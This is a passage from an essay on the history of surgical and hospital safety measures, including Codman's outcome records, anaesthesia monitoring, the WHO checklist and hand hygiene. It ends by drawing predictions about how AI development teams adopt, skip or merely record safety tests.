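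The causes were also open to argument, and Codman was judging himself. The patient who died after the kidney operation had severe heart disease. He reasoned that her death was a calamity if a blood clot in the lung killed her, but that he had misjudged her strength if her heart failed. He admitted that he was not a rapid or skilful operator, yet he attributed the hernias to "the weaknesses of modern surgery, not my weaknesses". He concluded that his hospital needed more patients rather than more skill.

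### Why Boston refused it

Codman understood why his colleagues resisted. Few surgeons had results so much better than their peers' that they would welcome a comparison. Analysing results was tedious, nobody would pay for it, and any faults it exposed would mean more work for committees. He wrote that each practical man would wait for somebody else to do it.

The system also threatened how surgeons advanced. Massachusetts General promoted them by seniority, although its trustees had formally resolved to consider fitness. A senior post brought rich private patients, and Codman compared its value to that of a seat on the stock exchange. Published results might show that a junior surgeon deserved the post more than a senior one. A low death rate did not necessarily earn respect, because a surgeon whose patients always recovered got no reputation for "nerve".

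In 1914 Codman resigned in protest against the seniority system, then applied to become surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his results over ten years had been better than any other surgeon's. The others had no comparable records, so the trustees could not have checked his claim. The following year he unveiled a cartoon at a medical meeting. It showed the residents of Boston's wealthy Back Bay as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to Harvard's doctors while the hospital's trustees wondered whether to tell the truth.

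He lost friends, the chairmanship of the local medical society and his teaching post at Harvard. Donabedian reports that his income also fell noticeably. Other doctors sent him few patients, and on average he filled fewer than half of his ten beds. By 1919 the hospital had closed and he was in debt.

Codman's manner made him easy to dismiss, but a tactful reformer would have faced some of the same objections, and a few were sound. Two equally good surgeons, each with a true death rate of 2%, could easily have two deaths and eight deaths after 260 operations each. A hospital that promoted the surgeon with two deaths over the other would be rewarding luck. Promoting surgeons on their results might also encourage them to refuse the sickest patients, and Donabedian notes that Codman never thought of statistically adjusting results for how ill the patients were. Reviewing each case reduced the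 problem, since a reviewer could see that a patient had already been dying, but then much depended on the reviewer's judgment.

Berwick (1989), in *E.A. Codman and the Rhetoric of Battle*, adds that a surgeon controls only part of a patient's outcome, which also depends on nurses, laboratories, equipment and other specialists. Berwick, who admired Codman, thought doctors would not welcome the study of outcomes as long as others might use it to blame or sue them for the whole hospital's failures. Codman's list did allow for failures of care and equipment, but his plan for promotion attributed the results to a single surgeon.

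### What hospitals kept

Hospitals took up the less threatening parts. By 1918, three hospitals in New York and Philadelphia held weekly meetings to review results, and Massachusetts General published summaries of cases in which the patient had died and later also kept end result cards. In 1913 the newly founded American College of Surgeons made Codman chairman of its committee on hospital standards. The college's *The "Minimum Standard" Document* traces the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals, formed in 1951, to his committee.

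The American College of Surgeons adopted its first standard for hospitals in December 1919. It fitted on one page, but only 89 of 692 hospitals with a hundred beds or more met it in the college's first survey, according to a 1931 college address. The rules grew to 152 pages by 1970, but a hospital could still satisfy them without knowing how its patients were a year after treatment. In 1989 Donabedian welcomed the accreditors' new interest in measuring performance as a return to Codman's principles after "long years of unfortunate neglect".

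Morbidity and mortality conferences, at which doctors discuss cases that went badly, also owe something to Codman. American hospitals have had to include them in specialist training since 1983. *Evolving from Morbidity and Mortality to a Case-based Error Reduction Conference* lists their usual faults, including haphazard data, isolated anecdotes and too much attention to individual performance. Doctors at these conferences examine failures, as Codman wished, but without a count of all patients they cannot tell whether failures are becoming rarer.

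### Anaesthesia monitors and malpractice

Anaesthetists accepted a different safety step in the 1980s with very little resistance. An anaesthetised patient often cannot breathe unaided, so the anaesthetist passes a tube into the windpipe and connects it to a breathing machine. If the tube goes into the gullet by mistake, or a hose comes loose, the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. Anaesthetists had traditionally watched for trouble by checking the pulse, blood pressure and skin colour, but skin turns blue only when the blood is already short of oxygen.

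Two new instruments gave earlier warning. A pulse oximeter clips to a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less red light than oxygen-poor blood. The device uses the part of the signal that varies with the heartbeat, which comes from the arteries, to calculate the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The lungs give off carbon dioxide continually and the stomach gives off almost none, so a flat trace shows that the breathing tube is probably in the wrong place, often before the oxygen level has fallen.

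The pressure to change came largely from lawsuits. A wave of malpractice claims began in the mid-1970s, and in 1982 a national television programme warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia. Anaesthetists at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals were 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts, according to *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020). Harvard insured itself against such claims. *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports that questions from its insurer led the anaesthesia department to set up a committee, which Eichhorn chaired.

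Harvard Medical School's anaesthesia department adopted minimum monitoring standards in March 1985 and revised them that July, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring*. The standards were mandatory at all nine of the department's hospitals. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (*JAMA*, 1986) reported that the committee had expected resistance but met none, and described the effort and expense required as manageable.

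The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in October 1986. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use an alarm that sounded if the ventilator became disconnected. Eichhorn recalls that the organisers feared opposition, since doctors dislike taking orders, but the resolution passed easily because most anaesthetists already did much of this. The society only encouraged oximeters at first, because not every hospital had one. It required them from 1989, and capnographs later.

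The society deliberately called its rules "standards" rather than guidelines. An anaesthetist who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court. Following them might also bring cheaper insurance. Harvard's premiums for anaesthetists fell by 33% in 1989 alone and by 66% between 1986 and 1991. The savings came too late to explain the first adoption, which had more to do with fear of claims, but by 1990 the society was telling members that monitoring might help them negotiate better terms.

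Eichhorn regards the lower premiums as a form of proof, because insurers do not give money away. The lower premiums are good evidence that insurers expected to pay less in claims. But premiums also depend on court awards, changes in the law and the insurer's investments, and Eichhorn gives no figures for other specialties over the same years. Better drugs and training could also have prevented some accidents.

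The drop in accidents is some evidence that the standards worked, but the numbers are small. Among about a million fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988, there were 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia, and only one happened after the standards took effect. If the standards had made no difference and the number of operations had been steady, about three of the 11 would be expected in the later period. Chance alone would produce one or none roughly one time in five. A later review by Eichhorn, covering more patients, reported a more than fivefold drop in catastrophic accidents, but it too compared one period with an earlier one.

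### The Danish trial

By 1993, oximeters were in wide use, though few data showed that patients did better with them. *Randomized evaluation of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients. I* (Moller, Pedersen and colleagues, 1993) described a trial in Denmark. After staff had placed patients on the operating lists, the researchers randomly assigned operating theatres to use oximeters or not. For emergencies, they drew envelopes. The staff who later looked for complications did not know which patients had been monitored. The table shows the main results.

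| Result | With oximeter (10,312 patients) | Without (10,490 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen loss detected | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| Signs of poor blood supply to the heart | 12 patients | 26 patients |
| Left the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |

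Patients without an oximeter probably lost oxygen at least as often, but nobody noticed. In a smaller Danish trial, every patient had an oximeter, but staff could not see the readings for one group. Patients whose readings were visible suffered less oxygen loss, so anaesthetists did use the information to correct the problem. But in the large trial, complications and deaths did not measurably fall. Fewer patients with oximeters showed signs of heart trouble, but this was one favourable result among many comparisons.

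In *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) reviewed five trials and found no evidence that oximeters improved patients' outcomes. They point out that the Danish trial was large enough to detect a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that oximeters prevent a large share of ordinary complications, such as pneumonia and wound infection. Most moderate dips in oxygen may do no lasting harm.

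But anaesthetists had bought oximeters mainly to prevent rare disasters, and the trial was far too small to show whether they did. Its three deaths against four are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 90% to a fourfold increase. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a trial would need about 120,000 patients in each group to detect a halving of such deaths, and more than four million in each for accidents as rare as the 11 in a million at Harvard. The Danish hospitals also had high standards of care, so oximeters might do more good where staff are fewer or less well trained.

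Nobody is likely to run the larger trial. Eichhorn argues that a control group without safety monitoring would be unethical, and Pedersen and colleagues note that many anaesthetists will no longer work without an oximeter. In the Danish trial, 80% of the anaesthetists felt more secure with one, and 18% said it had helped them avoid a serious event. That 18% may have been right, but an anaesthetist who sees the reading fall and corrects it cannot know whether the patient would otherwise have come to harm.

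### Why monitors spread and end result cards did not

Anaesthetists adopted monitoring before there was good evidence that it improved outcomes, and they kept it after a large trial found no overall benefit. Boston's surgeons refused a system designed to produce evidence about outcomes. Oximeters took seconds to attach, helped anaesthetists during operations and offered them some protection in court, whereas end result cards didn't help surgeons while they operated and might record their mistakes a year later.

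As with ether and hand washing, other differences could also explain the contrast. The two cases are some seventy years apart, and warning of danger is a different kind of safety step from judging results. Codman worked largely alone and ridiculed the men he needed to persuade, whereas Ellison Pierce, a president of the anaesthetists' own society, started its standards committee. The national standards also bound all anaesthetists at once, so none lost time or money to a colleague who skipped monitoring.

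Anaesthetists studied their failures using records that insurers had collected. APSF reported in 1987 that the national committee had read case files from Harvard's insurer and a study of closed malpractice claims before deciding that better monitoring would do the most good. Codman had asked hospital trustees to pay for this kind of inquiry, but they had little reason to, since bad results cost them nothing, while an insurer had to pay for them. The files were poor evidence in some ways, because they covered only injuries that led to claims and included no comparison group. But the committee could use them to look for common causes without ranking anaesthetists or deciding whom to promote.

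## Checklists and hand hygiene in hospitals since 1999

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a checklist for surgical teams. One of its 19 items concerns the pulse oximeter, but most are things to say aloud. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes its three pauses. In the "sign in", before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm who the patient is and which operation is planned, and go through allergies, the airway and the risk of heavy bleeding. In the "time out", just before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each mention what might go wrong. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. In the "sign out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the counts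 of needles, sponges and instruments, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

The checklist pauses are short. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, timed them in 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital. The median sign in took 1.8 minutes, and the time out and sign out took 0.7 minutes each. Together that is about three minutes, or 2% of the median 2 hours 41 minutes in the operating theatre. The shortest operation took 33 minutes from the patient's arrival to departure, so for a surgeon with a day of such cases the share would be nearer a tenth. The teams also covered only about half the checklist items, and a full reading would presumably take longer.

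### Trials of the checklist

Haynes and colleagues, with Gawande as senior author, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, New Delhi and rural Tanzania. Data collectors followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, until discharge or for 30 days, whichever came first. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, a change too small for any one surgeon to notice, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

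The study compared patients treated with the checklist to patients treated before it was introduced, so other changes could have affected the results. Haynes and colleagues kept the whole study under a year to limit this. They thought it impossible to assign the checklist to some operating theatres at random because staff would carry the habit to the others. Results from individual hospitals show how hard it is to tell what caused the improvement. One hospital gave antibiotics on time to only 30% of its patients before the checklist and 96% with it, and its wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. That hospital had 9% of the patients but accounts for more than half of the overall fall in wound infections. At another hospital, staff were already completing six basic safety measures for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist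 may have improved teamwork there in ways nobody measured, or the hospital may have been improving anyway.

Ontario provided a much larger test when it required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and nearly all of them adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after it at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both differences could easily have arisen by chance. The result was compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That range includes a modest benefit, but not a fall in deaths of nearly half, as in the eight hospitals.

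*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues) reports a stepped-wedge trial in Norway, a design in which every group eventually adopts the new practice, but in random order. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals began using the checklist one after another, three to four weeks apart. The researchers compared each specialty's results before and after it began, and the specialties still waiting gave some indication of what was happening without the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, and patients went home almost a day sooner on average. Neither the length of operations nor the total time in theatre changed significantly, so the checklist did not measurably slow the work.

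Deaths in the Norwegian trial fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. Detecting a difference that large would take about 5,600 patients in each group, by the sample-size formula given earlier, and the trial had roughly 2,000. The fall was also concentrated in the smaller hospital, where deaths went from 1.9% to 0.2%, while they barely changed in the larger one.

*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, criticised the trial for leaving out the quarter of operations in which staff had not used the whole list. Teams may skip items when a case is urgent or going badly, and excluding those cases would make the checklist look more effective than it is. Haugen and colleagues also reported the result for all operations, which was only slightly weaker, at 12.4%. A more serious problem is that orthopaedic operations, which had few complications,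 made up 33% of the cases without the list and 55% of those with it. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but with only five groups in the trial, the result depends heavily on the adjustment. The same review describes a trial in India that randomised 700 patients. Deaths fell significantly but the total complication rate did not, and the surgical teams knew which patients were in which group.

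Every hospital in South Carolina was later invited to join a voluntary twelve-step checklist programme, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. Fourteen had finished it by the end of 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) reports that deaths within 30 days of surgery at those hospitals fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while at the state's 44 other hospitals they rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. The difference between the two changes is 0.75 percentage points, or about 22% of the starting rate. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme. But hospitals that complete twelve voluntary steps probably have managers who also improve care in other ways, so their death rates might have improved more than the other hospitals' even without the checklist.

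Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues studied 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation. The death rate had been almost flat from 2000 until the programme began, fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were adopting the list, and then fell more slowly. It reached 0.46% in 2014, compared with the 0.72% expected from the earlier trend. Patients admitted without an operation showed no such improvement. The researchers had no measure of how well teams used the list, and they accept that figures of this kind cannot establish the cause.

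| Place | How the list came in | Comparison | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | Pilot with local leaders and training | Earlier patients | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Required, with limited training | Earlier patients | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Norway, two hospitals | Trial with standard lectures | Specialties starting in random order | 1.6% | 1.0% |
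| South Carolina, 14 hospitals | Voluntary twelve-step programme | 44 other hospitals | 3.38% | 2.84% |
| Scotland | Required, with training and feedback | Earlier trend, and patients without operations | 0.76% (2000) | 0.46% (2014) |

### Why the results differ

Ontario's patients started at lower risk, so there was less for a checklist to prevent. In the four richer hospitals of the original pilot, where the starting death rate was closer to Ontario's, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%. That difference was not statistically significant either. Three months is also a short time to learn a new routine. Scottish hospitals took about three years to make the list nearly universal.

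Ramsay and colleagues put more weight on how the checklist was introduced. They say Ontario mandated it with limited training and support. Scotland also mandated it, but nurses or doctors led its introduction in each hospital, staff from across the country met twice a year to compare methods, and each theatre suite displayed charts of how often its teams used it. If the checklist did contribute to the fall in Scottish deaths, a mandate alone cannot explain Ontario's disappointing result.

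This explanation suits the checklist's supporters, because it lets them blame poor results on poor use, much as Lister did when other surgeons failed with carbolic acid. Haynes and Gawande co-wrote the Scottish study, and Ariadne Labs, which Gawande directed, was a partner in the South Carolina programme. But observers in the operating theatre can test the explanation by scoring how well each team uses the list.

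### Recorded use and actual use

The safety agency for England and Wales required all hospitals to adopt the checklist by February 2010, according to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*. Hospital audits soon showed high compliance. But *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports that when researchers then watched 294 operations at five British hospitals, teams often left the checklist incomplete. Teams attempted the time out in 87% of operations but covered all of its information in only 48%. They attempted the sign out in 9%. Attempt rates varied by hospital but not by specialty. At one hospital teams attempted the time out in 42% of operations, and at another in all of them.

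Surgical teams may behave better than usual when an observer is in the room. In Copenhagen, Møller and colleagues used an "OR Black Box", which records video and sound in the operating theatre along with the patient's vital signs. They counted a checklist item as done if anyone said it aloud at the right stage, and compared the recordings with the boxes a nurse had ticked in the electronic patient record.

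| Pause | Items ticked in the record | Items spoken on the video |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | 80% | 40% |
| Time out | 95% | 47% |
| Sign out | 92% | 57% |
| All three | 89% | 47% |

False recording may not explain all of the gap, because a nurse can check an allergy or a consent form without saying so. But the checklist is partly meant to let the whole team hear the answers, and in the video, on average, only three-quarters of the people present had stopped what they were doing to listen.

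In 31 of the 45 operations, the sign-in record was nearly complete, with 12 of its 15 items ticked every time. In the other 14, nurses had left most of the anaesthetist's items blank. These patchy records may well have been more accurate. A manager who saw only the records would have praised the 31 teams and asked the other 14 to explain themselves, which would teach staff to tick every box.

A Belgian team, Rennie, Soenens and colleagues (2026), found much the same in operations on blood vessels. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* reviewed recordings of 212 procedures. Staff reported completing 95.5% of the items in the time out, but the recordings showed that they completed 46.8%. The patient's name was almost the only item for which the report and the recording agreed. Each study comes from a single hospital that had chosen to install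 recorders, and both have links to the company that makes the recorders. Møller and colleagues assessed their videos at the company's offices, and its founder, Teodor Grantcharov, is one of their co-authors. The British study used human observers and no recorder, so the gap is unlikely to be a product of the equipment.

Teams may say a checklist item aloud without checking it. In 2021 the surgeon Oliver Muensterer and colleagues published an experiment in which the person leading the time out in children's operations sometimes made a deliberate mistake, such as naming the wrong side of the body. The teams missed nearly half of the mistakes. Tartaglia and Matos (2022), in *Surgical safety checklist*, cite the experiment as evidence that a badly introduced list loses its expected benefit. By contrast, *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* describes an American hospital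 where teams stopped ten time outs over a safety concern, although most time outs lasted less than a minute and somebody was visibly distracted in one in ten.

Ticking boxes without doing the checks also makes the trials harder to interpret. Staff in the Norwegian study reported their own use of the list. If they ticked boxes as freely as the teams in Copenhagen did, many operations counted as fully compliant were not, and a properly used list might do more good than the trial showed. The same may be true of Ontario, where a hospital's claim to be using the checklist was little evidence of what happened in its theatres. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, a Toronto group that included Urbach, interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014). They found that teams reviewed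 the list inconsistently and often documented it as complete when it was not.

### Who objected, and why

Resistance from senior doctors was the most common obstacle to introducing the WHO surgical safety checklist in England, according to interviews with 119 theatre staff at ten hospitals (Russ, Sevdalis and colleagues, *A Qualitative Evaluation of the Barriers and Facilitators Toward Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, 2015). Managers at some hospitals had planned the introduction in stages, while at others the checklist had simply appeared in the theatre one day. In Belgium, Rennie and colleagues found that teams with more experienced surgeons were less likely to begin the time out or to complete it thoroughly.

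Experienced surgeons may skip the checklist because they have had few disasters over long careers, though such a record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. They also have the least status to gain from a routine that begins with a nurse asking them to give their name. But the link between experience and skipping the checklist is not enough to show that pride is the cause, since senior surgeons may also operate with teams who know the routine well enough to shorten it.

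Staff at 18 French cancer centres gave more practical reasons. Fourcade, Blache and colleagues (2012), in *Barriers to Staff Adoption of a Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that at 16 of the centres the list duplicated checks that staff already made. Poor communication between surgeon and anaesthetist was a barrier at ten centres, time spent on the list for no perceived benefit at nine, and traditional hierarchy at six. Reformers who blame only arrogant surgeons would therefore overlook duplication, which was a problem at nearly every centre.

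In poorer hospitals the mismatch could be greater. For *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013) spent 112 hours observing operating theatres at two British hospitals and one in Africa. In both settings, many staff saw value in the checklist and some resented it. *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, a 2026 survey of hospitals in Zhongshan, China, found that staff scored 76% on a test of their knowledge of the time-out but carried it out at a rate of only 45%. It attributes much of the gap to hierarchy and to overworked surgeons, who have to cover wards and outpatient clinics as well as operations.

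Surgeons who complain that the list does not fit their work are often right. At one of the eight pilot hospitals, staff already used an oximeter and confirmed the patient's identity in every operation before adopting the list, so those items could not have improved anything there. Introductions help a team of strangers more than one that works together every day. The sign out comes at a particularly bad time, when the anaesthetist is waking the patient and the surgeon may already have left. The British observers almost never saw it done, and thought this was a sign that it fitted poorly with normal theatre work. The Norwegian hospitals sensibly moved it to before the lead surgeon left the room.

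WHO expected hospitals to make such changes, and all eight pilot hospitals adjusted the list to their own routines. Adapting the list can also make it longer. The Copenhagen version had 28 items, nine more than the original. A surgeon who thinks an item is useless can tick it in a second rather than spend weeks arguing with a committee to have it removed. If every box is ticked, managers have no sign that the list fits badly.

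A well-used checklist may also save time. Periop Leader, a trade publication, summarised a study of 591 operations, of which 110 had at least one recorded delay. Half of the delays involved missing equipment. Teams had gone through 80.5% of the checklist items purposefully in operations without a delay, and 77.1% in those with one. The share of items they merely completed was about the same in both groups. The difference is small, and a disorganised day could cause both careless use of the checklist and missing equipment. If further studies confirm the link, saving time would give surgeons a reason to use the list even though they cannot see any deaths it prevents.

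### Hand hygiene

Cleaning hands between patients slows work more directly than a checklist does, because a nurse faces the choice many times an hour. In Vienna, students began to neglect Semmelweis's chlorine wash within months. A century and a half later, *Compliance with Handwashing in a Teaching Hospital* (Pittet, Mourouga and Perneger, 1999) reported that staff at Geneva's university hospital cleaned their hands on 48% of the 2,834 observed occasions when they should have. Nurses complied 52% of the time and doctors 30%.

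Compliance was lowest where staff needed to wash their hands most often. It was 36% in intensive care, where there were about 20 occasions for washing per hour of patient care, and 59% on the children's wards, where there were about eight. The link between workload and lower compliance remained after Pittet and colleagues adjusted for the type of ward and the staff member's profession, although the differences between wards could also reflect sicker patients or different tasks.

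The time handwashing takes makes low compliance less surprising. If walking to a sink, washing and drying takes a minute, 20 washes an hour take up a third of working time, and no hospital had provided the staff to cover that. Voss and Widmer (1997), in *No Time for Handwashing!?*, calculated that an intensive care team of 12 would spend a combined 16 hours of a day shift at the sink if everyone followed the rules. With an alcohol rub at the bedside, they would spend three. Full compliance with handwashing would have meant neglecting patients in other ways, so staff who skipped it were not necessarily indifferent to infection.

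Geneva's hospital therefore put alcohol rub within reach of every bed. It also put up posters, observed staff twice a year and told them the results. Pittet, Hugonnet and colleagues (2000), in *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Wide Programme to Improve Compliance with Hand Hygiene*, reported that compliance rose from 48% in 1994 to 66% in 1997. Staff washed with soap about as often as before, so the whole increase came from alcohol rub, the quicker method. The share of patients with an infection caught in hospital fell from 16.9% to 9.9%. Without a comparison hospital, we cannot attribute that whole fall to the programme, but the change in behaviour is hard to explain without it.

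Doctors hardly improved, although they had the same bottles, posters and feedback as the nurses. The time and effort of washing therefore cannot have been their only reason for not cleaning their hands. A doctor who visits many patients briefly seldom learns which ones later developed an infection, and a nurse will find it hard to correct a consultant. The Geneva figures do not show which of these two factors mattered more.

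Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, used electronic sensor data to study 13.7 million occasions for hand cleaning among 4,157 staff at 35 American hospitals. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift. It fell further when the work was more intense, and was higher after a longer break between shifts. The study compared the same people at different hours, so careless staff working late cannot explain the decline. Dai and colleagues attribute it to fatigue, which leaves people with less energy for a duty secondary to their main task. Jobs that pile up before a handover could also explain part of it.

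Hospitals probably overestimate hand hygiene compliance when they use human observers to measure it. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Monitoring* (2014), Srigley, Furness and colleagues used electronic dispensers at a Canadian hospital to count how often staff cleaned their hands with and without an auditor in sight. In the corridors, staff used the dispensers about three times as often when they could see the auditor.

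Continuous monitoring avoids that problem, and it can raise compliance sharply when staff see the results. In an intensive care unit in New York State, remote reviewers used cameras pointed at the sinks and dispensers to check whether staff cleaned their hands within ten seconds of entering or leaving a patient's room. *Using High-Technology to Enforce Low-Technology Safety Measures* (Armellino, Hussain and colleagues, 2012) reported compliance of under 10% during the first 16 weeks, when staff received no feedback. The unit then began to show its current rate on screens in the corridor. Compliance rose to 82% over the next 16 weeks and averaged 88% for more than a year afterwards. The cameras ran throughout, so the improvement came from the feedback.

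Whether such habits outlast the monitoring is less clear. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, followed hospitals that tracked each person's hand cleaning with an electronic badge. Compliance rose sharply at first, then drifted down while the system was still on. When hospitals stopped monitoring individuals, compliance fell below its starting level. Staff may have come to clean their hands for the sake of the record and lost some of their earlier reasons for doing it, as Rogers suspected of people who adopt a practice for a reward. Hospitals may also have stopped monitoring just when managers were losing interest in hand hygiene generally, in which case the badges did not cause the drop.

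### Recorders in the operating theatre

Theatre recorders could bring continuous monitoring to the checklist. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the Belgian study, Turley and Brindle (2026) argue that a camera "gradually melts into the background", whereas a visiting observer is expensive, makes mistakes and changes how the team behaves. They add that in an ordinary audit the person who reports compliance belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report high compliance. They would use the recordings to show teams where their routine has become box-ticking, and to redesign lists that do not suit the work. Turley helped to develop the rating scale that Rennie and colleagues applied to the videos, so the commentary is not disinterested. Its point about audits is still sound, given how far the records and the videos disagreed.

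A finding from one Belgian hospital suggests that making checklists electronic is not an easy way to get teams to complete them. Teams covered fewer items with an electronic list (142 procedures) than with a paper one (70 procedures), and communicated about equally well with both.

Video recording exposes staff to more risk than a checklist does. A ticked box protects a surgeon if something goes wrong, but a video of a skipped time out could be used in a disciplinary hearing or a lawsuit. Staff may also dislike having their conversations, their mistakes and their treatment of one another on file, even if nobody intends to use the recordings. Codman's colleagues in Boston had similar objections, because they expected any record of their failures to count against them. A hospital's promise to use the recordings only for learning gives staff little protection unless the law or a contract supports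 it. The camera in the New York unit avoided most of these problems because it filmed dispensers and produced one figure for everybody, whereas recording the faces and voices of a team of six leaves little anonymity.

The Copenhagen hospital dealt with objections to recording by requiring everyone in the theatre, including the patient, to agree in writing beforehand. If anyone refused, staff switched the recorder off. This respected the objectors but weakened the evidence, because the teams most uncomfortable about being watched could avoid being recorded. Those who agreed knew the camera was running and still spoke fewer than half of the checklist items aloud.

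## What the surgical record predicts for machine-learning teams, and where the comparison fails

The history of surgery suggests five predictions about teams that build AI systems. Because the predictions come from the surgical cases, they have to be tested on evidence from AI teams. Each prediction also needs an observation that would count against it. Otherwise, a supporter could explain away any result, much as Lister could blame a colleague's infected wound on careless dressing.

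### Steps that improve what a team already measures

Teams will first adopt the safety steps that also improve a result they already track. Ether and asepsis helped the surgeon with his own work, while Semmelweis's chlorine wash did not. An AI team is therefore likely to adopt a test for false answers, which annoy paying customers, sooner than a test of whether the model helps people make weapons, even if both take as much work. The prediction is wrong if teams adopt tests with no commercial use just as early when nobody outside the team asks for them.

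The experience of large internet companies gives some support to the prediction from surgery. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe site reliability engineering, the discipline these companies use to keep their services running. A team agrees in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure it will tolerate. If the target is 99.9% availability, the budget is about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A team that has used up its budget delays new features. The companies already had a reason to prevent downtime, because it loses them money and users notice it at once. But Kroll and colleagues argue that this was not enough. Engineers also had to persuade executives to commit to the limit beforehand. Executives often kept the power to override it, but using that power required a formal review.

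### Steps whose benefit no single team can see

Teams will cut these steps as a deadline approaches unless somebody outside the team requires them. Hospital staff in Geneva cleaned their hands least often where they were busiest, even though they had seen patients with infections. An AI team may never have seen the harm its safety steps are meant to prevent. Suppose a team releases five models a year, each release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a long test would halve that chance. The team can expect one serious failure every 20 years without the test and one every 40 years with it, so its own record will not show whether the test was worth the delay. Even 20 such teams pooling their results would have only 100 releases a year, and the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 4,700 releases with the test and as many without it.

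Kroll and colleagues cite a similar cut by the US Navy, which dropped safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner. The submarine later sank, but nobody has established for certain why, so the case is better evidence of the pressure to cut safety work than of the harm that follows. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied hazard analysis, a method of working out in advance how a system could cause harm, to AI products. In one of its scenarios, an analyst has too little time to review the data before launch, and the safety filter is badly designed as a result. The analysis identified this as a possibility, but the researchers did not observe it.

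It would count against the prediction if teams regularly dropped product features to keep such tests at full length as the launch date approached, when no regulator, customer or company-wide rule required the tests.

### Required steps that staff had no part in shaping

When a manager or regulator imposes a step that staff did not help to design and see no use for, staff will tend to record it as done without fully doing it. The surgical checklist is the main precedent, and the gap between records and practice found in Britain, Belgium and Denmark also appeared in Colorado, where hospitals reported that using the list was standard practice. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to ten hospitals there and found that teams did not fully comply with the checklist.

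*Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study inside one company, asked staff which legal requirements for AI seemed worth the effort. Staff saw much value in telling users they were dealing with an AI system. They rated technical documentation, data governance and risk management as high effort and low impact, a group labelled "Money Pit". The study concludes that "compliance experienced as box-ticking will be approached as box-ticking". Its evidence covers what staff thought of the requirements, not whether they filled in false records. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, also warns that committees and documents can become "symbolic compliance" if they do not affect what a company releases.

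Staff attitudes may matter less if someone checks the work. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that companies will settle for visible signals of safety when these cost less than real precautions and enforcers can act only on what they can verify. In a simplified version, doing a test properly costs m, producing convincing paperwork alone costs s, and an inspector catches the deception with probability q and imposes a penalty F. Paperwork alone is the cheaper choice whenever

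s + q × F < m

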